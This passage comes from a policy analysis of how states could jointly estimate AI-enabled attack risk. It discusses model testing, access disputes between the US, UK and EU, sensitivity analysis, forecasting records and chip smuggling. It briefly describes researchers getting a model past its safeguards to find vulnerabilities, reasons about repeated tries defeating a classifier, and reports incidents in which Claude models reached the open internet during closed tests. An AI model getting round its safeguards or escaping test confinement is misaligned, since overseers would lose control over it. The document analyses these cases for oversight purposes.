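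Testers often need special techniques to draw out everything a model can do, and Thurnherr warns that attackers could use the same techniques. An estimator needs only the test result, but it is hard to judge without knowing the method, because a score of zero might mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers did not try hard enough.

Developers' legal worries are mostly about disclosing incident logs and safeguard failures. If an attacker used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the victims' lawyers would look for evidence that the developer had known about the weakness. A court can order a company to hand over such records, but potential plaintiffs learn from earlier disclosure what to ask for, and the company may lose legal privilege over an internal review by giving it to a government.

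Precise promises also expose developers to fines. California's SB-53 law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and it sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. A developer that never stated a risk limit would be hard to fine for exceeding one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept.

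Legal caution and trade secrecy can't fully explain this vagueness, though. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, so competitors have already published much of what one developer leaves out.

Outsiders can test a released model, but they then measure s and b together. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, illustrate the problem. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Attempts to get past Fable 5's safeguards provide evidence about b, and tests of Mythos 5 provide evidence about s.

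Suppose an outsider has only the guarded version and finds that 0.5% of attempts both get past the safeguards and succeed. That could mean that s is 5% and b is 10%, or that s is 1% and b is 50%. With N = 20, a = 0.1 and c = 1, either pair gives 0.01 expected attacks a year. If thieves then copied the weights and stripped out the safeguards, b would become 100%. The expected number would rise to 0.1 a year if s is 5%, but only to 0.02 if s is 1%. (The 0.1 exceeds the example's upper limit of 0.05 because that limit assumes the safeguards still work half the time.)

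Published safeguard figures are not enough to determine b either. Anthropic reports that an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocks one known method of getting past Fable's safeguards in over 99% of cases. If an attacker had an independent 1% chance on each try, 100 tries would give a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help, and its monitoring might catch the attacker well before the hundredth try. But the attacker could also look for a different method. To derive b from the 99% figure, an estimator would need to know how many tries attackers get and how often they find new methods. The best evidence on both is in the developer's logs.

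### From the developer to its own government

Suppose State B in the invented example works like the United States, and a developer there obtained the 5% figure for s by testing a new model with its safeguards removed. At this stage the figure is proprietary, and the developer decides who sees it.

State B's government can then ask to test the model itself. In the United States, CAISI does this. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

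By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST says developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which testers need to measure s separately from b. State B's government can therefore learn the 5% or produce its own figure.

The agreements also let CAISI test models in classified environments, with evaluators from across the government taking part, and the results can become state secrets. US officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The developer's own 5% figure, held in company files, does not normally qualify. But if CAISI repeats the test with classified questions, the new result belongs to the government, and an agency can classify it for what it reveals about national security. The developer's staff may then need security clearances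 to see the result. State A might have got the original figure by signing a confidentiality agreement with the developer, but such an agreement would not give it access to a classified result.

The company still has an interest in the result after the government classifies it. US federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without legal authority, so CAISI would probably still want the developer's consent even after the security agencies had agreed to a release. State A therefore needs permission from both the agencies and the developer. If either refuses, State A is left with its guess of 0.5%, a tenth of State B's figure.

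Publication used to be another way for model details to reach other states. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), US Senator Ted Budd responded to the June instruction to stop publishing. He praised CAISI for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones and urged the White House to allow the research to be published where possible.

Even the Commerce Department's page announcing the May agreements was no longer available by 11 May, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), and the link later redirected to CAISI's website. The reason was unclear, and the department did not immediately respond to questions. The removal hid little, because outlets such as The Decoder had already reported the main terms. It is also weak evidence of a policy, since web pages also disappear for routine administrative reasons.

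### The suspension of June 2026

State A could instead ask the developer directly for the model, so that its own scientists can measure s. Britain has built much of its approach to AI safety on such requests. AISI relies on developers to volunteer their models, which they have often done before release. In April 2026, for example, AISI published its tests of Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's most capable model. It was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, which it did in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 65%, and the test did not involve a real group using the model. The results are still direct evidence about s, and any government can read them.

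In June the US government showed that it could stop foreigners from using a model at all. On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the directive and that foreign governments were among those who lost access.

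The letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this dispute, and outsiders cannot check the evidence it says the government gave it verbally.

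The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before release. AISI had therefore done some of its work before the directive and kept what it had learned, but a state that had planned to start testing after the release could not have tested either model while the controls were in force.

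A report about one weakness cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of sales of its newest model, which might make other developers less willing to look for weaknesses or let partners report them. They might instead follow Anthropic, which promised the government more information. It offered early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant ways to defeat those safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. The specific commitments about access and notification were all to the US government, although Anthropic hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination.

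*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the directive showed Washington could order developers to provide what Executive Order 14409 asks them to offer voluntarily. In July, CNBC cited two unnamed people as saying developers would now need government approval for their lists of partners with access to the most capable models. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that a White House official denied that the government approves releases and described companies' participation as voluntary. Both accounts could be true, because a developer that has just lost its main product for weeks may treat a request as an order.

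### The dispute over the UK institute

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. He also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to hold Mythos 5.1 back, but they had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the Financial Times.

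On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. According to Mint, a senior US official said the White House wanted to review the models and make sure US systems were secure before America's partners received them. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model" and said the reason was that the developers are American companies.

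The reason makes some sense for a model that finds software flaws. Every extra organisation with access could leak the model or its findings before US agencies have fixed their systems. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and they need time to fix it too. Anthropic had also already given Mythos 5.1 to some US organisations, any of which could suffer a leak. The claim that this was a standing policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of testing American models before release, unless US agencies had finished first on those occasions.

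AISI's exclusion also affects the quality of the evidence. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change took it as a sign of things to come and called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". Brundage's point is more immediate for a joint estimate, because if only the institute with less capacity can test the newest model, the value of s will be less certain even for the government that has it.

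On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give AISI models before release. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* adds, citing the Telegraph, that the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan had lobbied for the change. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, included no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. The reversal allows developers to share their models but does not require it, and neither report mentions whether AISI then received Mythos 5.1.

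A foreign government taking part in a joint estimate may have to find out which test results exist before it can ask for them. In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked whether AISI had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on models under test (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

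Delay makes whatever AISI does receive less useful. Mythos 5.1 came only 12 weeks after Mythos 5. If US agencies took a month to test a model before AISI could start, AISI would lose more than a third of that interval. The UK's value for s would then describe the newest model for only part of the year, even if the US never refused access.

### European access and confidentiality

The European Union has legal powers that AISI lacks. According to RUSI, Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act allow the European Commission's AI Office to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and appoint independent experts to help. But developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. AISI cannot fine a developer for what it finds, which probably helps explain why companies have volunteered models to it. But after the Mythos 5.1 decision, the campaigner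 Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth".

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, but Bloomberg reported that it did not have Mythos 5.1. ENISA's evidence was therefore about a model that was three months old and that Anthropic had replaced nine days earlier. This evidence could still help estimate s, since attackers may use older models, but it could not show how much the newest model had improved. The Commission had objected to the June suspension, calling security a shared problem and warning the United States not to discriminate against its partners.

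Article 78 of the AI Act also limits what the Commission can do with the information it receives. Officials must protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, and request only data that they strictly need. They must keep the data secure and delete it once they no longer need it. The article still allows the Commission and national authorities to exchange information and issue warnings within the EU.

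Sharing outside the EU is harder but possible. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulatory authorities in countries that have signed an agreement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. Britain's AISI and the United States' CAISI test models but do not regulate them, so neither clearly qualifies. Either country might have to receive the data through another body, or the Commission could ask the developer for its consent. A suitable agreement with China seems unlikely soon.

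A developer could also object that the Commission was using its powers for the wrong purpose. Those powers exist to enforce the Act and investigate systemic risks in the EU, and helping several states estimate a probability together is not obviously part of either task. The Commission's position would probably be easier to defend if it used the confidential results to reach a broad conclusion, such as a range for s, and shared only that.

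### A proposal for sharing among institutes

Thurnherr's 2025 paper proposes more detailed rules for what the UK and US institutes should share with the international network of AI safety institutes. Under these rules, the institutes consider whether the information could be sensitive company property, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If the answer to both is no, they should share it. If either answer is clearly yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might still share it with a particular ally. If the answers are unclear, they should decide case by case.

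| Tier | Information | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons from running an institute, and its research strategy; standards for testing models; standards for managing risk; testing software such as AISI's Inspect; definitions of an AI incident | Share with the network by default |
| "Gray area" | Early safety and evaluation research; results of pre-release tests, once the model is out; results of later tests; detailed test methods; risk estimates and forecasts of capabilities | Decide case by case |
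| "High trust" | Reports of cyber incidents at developers; results of pre-release tests, before the model is out; access to unreleased models; weights, training data, algorithms and other proprietary details | Do not share with the network by default, but consider particular allies |

Thurnherr excludes pre-release results and model access mainly to protect the institutes' relationship with developers. A leak to a commercial rival would make companies less willing to cooperate. A company with no legal duty to share could stop, and an institute might not know what to ask for. A leak to a rival state could also erode the British or American lead in AI. Thurnherr keeps detailed reports of cyber incidents out of the network because they could show how to steal a model, but says less detailed versions might be safe to share.

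The argument about trust assumes that developers can refuse to share information. Thurnherr acknowledges that the argument would be weaker if governments could compel them to share it, and that the whole scheme would need frequent revision. The risk of leaks would remain even then, and it would grow with each new recipient. That risk is a good reason not to send unreleased models to every institute in the network, but a weaker reason to keep them from a single close ally with secure facilities. The White House's September request was therefore stricter than Thurnherr's proposal.

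The categories are too broad for a joint estimate. A full report on an unreleased model and a statement that "s is between 2% and 5%" both count as pre-release results, although the statement reveals far less. Thurnherr recommends splitting the categories further, and separating ranges from the evidence behind them would be a useful first step. The "no brainers" tier and the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects would both align definitions without supplying any values.

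Thurnherr also warns against a research "monoculture", in which institutes avoid repeating one another's work and so miss mistakes. This supports letting at least one foreign institute run its own tests. If only the home government has examined a model, any error in that government's value for s enters the joint estimate unchecked.

### Whether governments have the information to share

A government cannot share what its developers never told it, which was Lee and Hedlin's concern about the incident line. This explains some of the missing inputs better than others.

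The argument fits the United States poorly for test results. CAISI has agreements with five leading developers and has often tested models without their safeguards. The dispute over AISI reversed the order that Lee and Hedlin describe, since developers had been showing their models to a foreign government until their own government asked them to wait. A new law requiring developers to give CAISI their test scores would not help State A much if the scores were then classified.

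Lee and Hedlin's argument is stronger for incident logs, security against theft and internal models. CAISI's agreements provide for some information sharing, but they are voluntary, and an agency does not learn about every failed break-in at a company by testing its model. Much of what outsiders know about incidents comes from developers. In September, for example, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its Claude models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests, but another developer could have kept similar incidents secret.

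Some of this is changing in the United States. California's SB-53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, which may pass the reports on to the federal government. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models. If companies comply, Washington will have much more information on b to contribute, though it will still have to decide whether to share any of it. China shows less sign of comparable change.

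Wider sharing could also make developers less willing to cooperate with governments. If State B passed the 5% to State A and it leaked, the developer might refuse to let State B test its next model, and State B would then have to guess s too. An official who wants a missing value should therefore find out who last held it before proposing a remedy. A reporting law can help if only the developer has the value, but if an agency has classified it, only that government can release it.

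## Finding out which missing inputs would change the estimate

Getting a classified or proprietary input can require persuading several agencies, an ally and a developer, so the parties should first work out which inputs could change their decisions.

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much an estimate changes as one input varies across its plausible range. The *value of information* is how much learning a fact is expected to improve a decision. An input can change the estimate a lot and still have no value of information. For example, if a government would act the same way whether there were 2 groups or 20, learning the number would not improve its decision.

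### Ranking the inputs

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input and holds the others fixed. The invented example multiplies its inputs (N × a × c × s × b), so raising N from 2 to 20 always makes the estimate ten times larger. Raising s from the bottom to the top of its range also multiplies the estimate by ten, while doing the same with b multiplies it by five and with c by four.

To turn these factors into shares of the total uncertainty, the parties must assume a probability distribution for each range. A *log-uniform* distribution gives equal probability to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio, so N is as likely to fall between 2 and 4 as between 5 and 10. This suits a quantity known only to within a factor of ten.

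The parties then take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the variances of independent quantities add up. For a log-uniform input,

variance of ln(input) = (ln(highest ÷ lowest))² ÷ 12

For N this gives (ln 10)² ÷ 12, or 0.44. The total for all four uncertain inputs is 1.26, so N accounts for about 35% of it.

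| Input | Highest ÷ lowest | Variance of the logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, capable and willing groups | 10 | 0.44 | 35% |
| s, success per attempt | 10 | 0.44 | 35% |
| b, chance that safeguards fail | 5 | 0.22 | 17% |
| c, chance that a capable model is within reach | 4 | 0.16 | 13% |

By this ranking, the parties should ask about N and s first, because learning either one exactly would cut the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest from 2,000 to 200. Learning c exactly would cut it only to 500.

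The shares depend on the ranges, which are also judgements. The attempt rate a has no share only because the parties agreed on 0.1. If they had given it a tenfold range, the inputs a, N and s would each account for about 26%. If an overconfident expert gives a hidden input too narrow a range, that input will look unimportant.

The calculation also assumes that the inputs vary independently, but c and b are both high where the available models are open-weight. If the two were perfectly correlated, together they would account for about 46% of the variance instead of 30%, more than either N or s. It might then be most useful to find out whether the best open-weight model is good enough for an attack, which anyone can test without access to classified or proprietary information.

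### A limit of 1% a year

The value of an input depends on what the parties will do with the estimate. Suppose they agree to pay $1 billion a year for joint security measures unless they can show that the chance of a catastrophic attack is below a limit of 1% a year. Their starting range runs from 0.0025% to 4.9%, so they have to pay.

If the parties learn that N is 2, the expected number of attacks with every other input at its highest is 2 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005, a chance of about 0.5% a year. This is below the limit, so they can decide without knowing s, b or c. If they learn that N is 20, the chance ranges from 0.025% to 4.9% a year, which still includes values above and below the limit. In that case, learning N removes a third of the variance but brings them no closer to a decision.

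In either case, the parties only need to know whether N, the number of groups, is four or fewer. At worst, each group adds 0.1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025 attacks a year, so four groups keep the total just under the limit and five exceed it. Under the log-uniform assumption, the chance that N is four or fewer is about 30%, so a truthful yes or no would save the parties $300 million a year on average, as much as learning N itself.

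The same test changes the ranking of the other inputs. There is also a 30% chance that s is 1% or less, which would settle the question. Learning c alone could never settle it, because the worst case is still 1.2% when c is at its lowest. An agency could therefore spend months clearing its chip-smuggling files for release and narrow the estimate by a factor of four without changing the decision.

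Agreeing on the public evidence first makes a yes-or-no question more useful. If published tests convinced both sides that s was no higher than 2%, they could instead ask whether N was ten or fewer, and the chance of a yes would rise from 30% to about 70%.

The question has to be about the states' combined list of groups. Otherwise State B, which has found only 2 groups, could truthfully answer yes while State A has a list of 20. Two states with four groups each could also both answer yes when the combined list has eight, enough to push the worst case to about 2%. Even with the combined list, a yes covers only groups that somebody has found. Repeated questions would reveal the number of groups, since five well-chosen ones are enough to identify any whole number from 2 to 20.

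All of this assumes a cautious rule under which the parties decide based on the worst case. If they paid only when their average estimate exceeded 1%, they would not pay at the start, because the average across the ranges is about 0.2%. Learning either that N was 20 or that s was 5% would raise the average to only about 0.5%, which would not change the decision. Learning both would raise it to about 1.3%, and the parties would pay. Governments therefore need to agree on how they will use the estimate before they can rank the secret inputs by importance.

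### Forecasts with and without classified access

A delegation with secret evidence will often expect others to defer to its estimate. US intelligence agencies accidentally created a partial test of whether others should defer. From 2010 they ran a prediction market on their classified network, where analysts traded points on whether events would happen, and the price of a contract served as the crowd's probability. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ended in 2020, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

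From 2010 to 2015 IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, also funded a forecasting competition among outside teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won it with thousands of forecasters who relied on open sources. Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues then compared the project with the classified market on 139 geopolitical questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Their score was based on the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The classified market scored 0.23 and the project's best method scored 0.15, about 35% lower.

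In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, disputed the widespread claim that the comparison proves amateurs were 30% better than analysts who could read intercepts. A Washington Post columnist had published the 30% figure in November 2013, before most of the 139 questions had closed. The project's best method gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1, while the analysts' figure was the price in a market with little trading. Goldstein's team had also picked the project's best method after seeing the results, although they replied that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

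When Leech and Yagudin compared the project's prediction market with the analysts' classified one, the two performed about equally. In a later article, IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), they estimated that the project's outside forecasters led by 10% in a fair comparison, but the difference was not statistically significant. A simple average of the outside forecasters' predictions did notably worse than the classified market.

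Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, defended the 35% as a fair description of its methods. They also reported that a market of only *superforecasters*, the top 2% of participants, did about as well as the best method the following year. This suggests that a market can perform as well as other methods if its traders are good enough. But no superforecaster market ran alongside the 2013–14 comparison, and they concede they have no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

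For a joint estimate, the near-tie between the two markets is more informative than the 35%. If access to secrets gave a large advantage on ordinary geopolitical questions, the analysts should have won easily. But other differences between the groups could have hidden a smaller advantage. The outsiders received $150 gift cards for a year's work, and the analysts chose which questions to answer. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the Arb review, points out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the rouble. Such an analyst would have had a security clearance but perhaps no classified information relevant to the question.

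Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the classified prediction market with the agencies' own written analysis. They took 99 questions from 41 respected classified reports, which expressed their forecasts in words, and had five experienced analysts estimate the probability that each report implied. The reports' forecasts missed the outcome by 0.416 on average, compared with 0.302 for the market. The market was still more accurate when the analysts took account of news since publication. Because the market's traders and the reports' writers both had classified access, the study compares ways of combining judgements and cannot show how much classified information improves a forecast.

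The readers may also have misjudged what the reports meant. Leech and Yagudin cite a reanalysis by Mandel (2019), who found that the reports looked more accurate when interpreted by better forecasters. The correlation was 0.98, though across only five readers. Mandel also found that the readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's.

A less noticed part of the Stastny and Lehner study comes closer to measuring the value of a secret document, because readers gave their own probabilities before and after reading each report. Their forecasts became more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that chance could explain. The readers might already have known some of the contents, so this probably understates what an outsider would learn. The reports were also hard to turn into numbers. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, interpretations of the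 same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. If a state persuades a rival to show it a secret assessment of N, one honest reader could easily take it to mean 3 and another 15.

Secret information can be decisive on a few questions even if it adds nothing on most. IFP gives Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example. US intelligence was calling the risk notable in early December 2021 and later very high, while forecasters on the public site Metaculus did not put it above 50% until mid-February. Good Judgment's Warren Hatch similarly acknowledges in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that public forecasts add little when leaders decide on the basis of classified data and outsiders have little to go on.

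Other evidence is scarce. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, complain that US intelligence agencies do not systematically score their own estimates. Even estimates that score well may go unused. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about the classified market, and one estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. More than half of the interviewees blamed a lack of interest in numerical probabilities. If the ministers who receive a joint estimate share that lack of interest, any input has almost no value, however much it changes the estimate.

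### From geopolitics to AI catastrophe

The 139 questions had answers within months, so Goldstein's team could check the forecasts against what happened. There is no such record for AI catastrophes. If the expected number of attacks in the invented example were 0.05 a year, the top of the range, the chance of ten years without an attack would still be about 61%. At the bottom of the range, it would be almost 100%. A decade without an attack would therefore be weak evidence about which forecaster was right.

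The scoring method also barely penalizes the errors that matter here. If the true chance of an attack is 4.9% a year and a forecaster says 0.0025%, the forecast is too low by a factor of almost 2,000, but on average the error would add less than 0.005 to a squared-error score. By comparison, the gap between the classified market and the Good Judgment Project was 0.08. A forecaster could therefore win a geopolitical tournament while being very bad at telling a one-in-20 risk from a one-in-40,000 risk.

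Geopolitical forecasters can also draw on reporters, satellite photographs and official statements, which often reveal part of what an intelligence service knows. An unpublished test of a new AI model may leave no such public evidence. If only people at one developer and one agency know that s is 5%, outsiders have no obvious way to work it out. The case for asking to see secret evidence is therefore probably stronger for s than the forecasting record suggests, but it is weaker for c, at least where published chip sales already give a rough answer.

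Leech and Yagudin suggest, with only 40% confidence, that expertise could also matter enough in machine learning to make specialists a better choice than general forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives some reason for doubt. In 2022 the institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about long-term dangers, including AI. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. But these were near-term questions, so the results cannot show which group is better at estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

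### Secrets that would not move the figure

People tend to overvalue secret information. Discussing the Arb review, Ruhl cites experiments in which participants gave information more weight because it was secret and assumed it was of higher quality. A delegate who says "you would agree if you had seen what I have seen" benefits from this tendency whether or not the evidence is good.

The other parties can test such a claim without seeing the evidence by asking which input it affects, in which direction, and whether it would move the estimate across the agreed limit. Suppose State A's delegate hints at alarming intelligence about smuggled chips. That would affect c, which is already 1 in the worst case, so the intelligence cannot raise the worst-case estimate. Suppose the delegate instead describes a terrifying plot by one of the 20 groups on State A's list. N already includes that group,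 so the plot changes the estimate only if it shows that s or b is higher than the parties assumed. By contrast, State B's test result for s would raise State A's estimate tenfold.

It also helps to ask the delegation to write down two estimates before the meeting, one with the secret and one without. It can keep the numbers private and report only whether they fall on opposite sides of the limit. If they don't, the delegation has no reason to demand that others defer to the secret, and the others have less reason to press for its release. Over several meetings, the parties can watch whether a delegation ever cites secret evidence against its own position. If its secrets always support the policy it already wanted, it is probably using them as an argument from authority or releasing only the convenient ones.

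A delegate who refuses to answer these questions isn't necessarily bluffing, because even naming the input can reveal, for instance, that a state has been testing models for a particular kind of attack. The other parties can still set each input in turn to either end of its range to find the most that the secret could change the estimate.

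## Estimating from public and declassified inputs

If a government will not release a hidden input, the parties can make a *public-only estimate*, which uses only published or declassified inputs. Every delegation then works from the same material, and an outsider without a security clearance can repeat the calculation, but the estimate is less precise.

### The procedure

1. Fix a cut-off date. Anything published later has to wait for the next edition.
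2. List the admissible sources.
3. Replace each hidden input with a public substitute, and record how the substitute differs from the thing it stands for.
4. Widen the range to allow for that difference.
5. Publish the model, with its ranges and code, so that each state can rerun it privately using its own secret values.

A cut-off date can exclude relevant evidence. One set for 18 November 2026 would have excluded US chip-licence figures that a congressional committee published the next day. But without a cut-off, a delegation that dislikes the result can keep the estimate open until a more favourable report appears.

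The parties should also check which date the evidence describes. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* notes that the Pentagon's report still carried missile-base maps dated April 2024. The Pentagon also left out several types of land-based missile because it had nothing new to report about them, so analysts now have to read several years' editions together. Someone who read only the latest edition could mistake an omission for a changed assessment.

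Admissible sources might include court files, trade statistics, published model tests and reviews such as the International AI Safety Report. The parties need to decide early whether to admit leaked documents. A leak does not declassify a document, so an American official might be unable to discuss one that other delegates could quote.

For the invented example, suppose the parties halve the bottom and double the top of each hidden input's range, except that c cannot exceed 1.

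| Input | Range with hidden evidence | Public-only range |
|---|---|---|
| N, capable and willing groups | 2 to 20 | 1 to 40 |
| a, attempts per group per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| c, chance that a capable model is within reach | 0.25 to 1 | 0.125 to 1 |
| s, success per attempt | 0.5% to 5% | 0.25% to 10% |
| b, chance that safeguards fail | 10% to 50% | 5% to 100% |

The results now range from one attack every 640,000 years to one every two and a half years. The highest rate is 256,000 times the lowest, up from 2,000 times. Doubling and halving is an arbitrary rule, and comparing old public estimates with figures that governments later released would give a better one.

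State A can then enter its secret count of 20 groups, and State B can enter its secret test result of 5%. With c = 1 and b = 50%, each gets a range from 0.0025 to 0.1 attacks a year. Both ranges contain 0.05, the answer they would get by combining their secrets, but neither state can tell where in its range the answer lies.

### Counting chips from outside

Public evidence is richest for c, because chips are physical goods that leave traces in court records, customs records and online shops. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It simulates two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on. In the other, front companies set up as real cloud providers,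 buy in bulk and re-export a portion. CNAS published the simulation code, so readers can change its assumptions.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a newer and larger figure, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of China's total.

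Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated the total computing power smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, it added up the amounts alleged in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a median estimate of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of vendors by the volume each one handles and got about 700,000.

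The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that comes to light. The alleged 300,000 would imply a total of 375,000 if that share were 80%, or three million if it were 10%, before any discount for false allegations. Epoch's central value of 25% draws partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives 80% as the top of the range, while a footnote gives 60%. A foreign analyst can spot that inconsistency and ask about it, but couldn't do so with a classified count.

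The CNAS and Epoch ranges overlap heavily with each other and with a third estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch's vendor numbers come partly from CNAS. Epoch also averaged two estimates of its own, which may count some of the same chips, and got a narrower range than either had alone. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the two estimates' errors are independent.

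Two companies, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. Megaspeed is the firm at the centre of the US smuggling investigation. Nvidia audited it in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of its 136,000 chips. But Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia later claimed, without giving a number, to have identified "substantially" all of them. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total falls by about two-fifths. Epoch's model does allow for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

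Customs data offers a partly separate check. Importing and exporting countries both record the same trade, so their figures should roughly match. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could ordinary differences in how customs offices record goods that pass through a third country, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

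Totals based on direct sightings are far smaller. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* describes a September 2026 study in which the research group C4ADS traced 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million. The article warns against confusing court files, trade records and modelled totals, because they measure different things. In the Supermicro case, for example, prosecutors describe $2.5 billion of purchases by an intermediary, but value the servers allegedly sent on to China in one period of 2025 at about $510 million, roughly a fifth as much.

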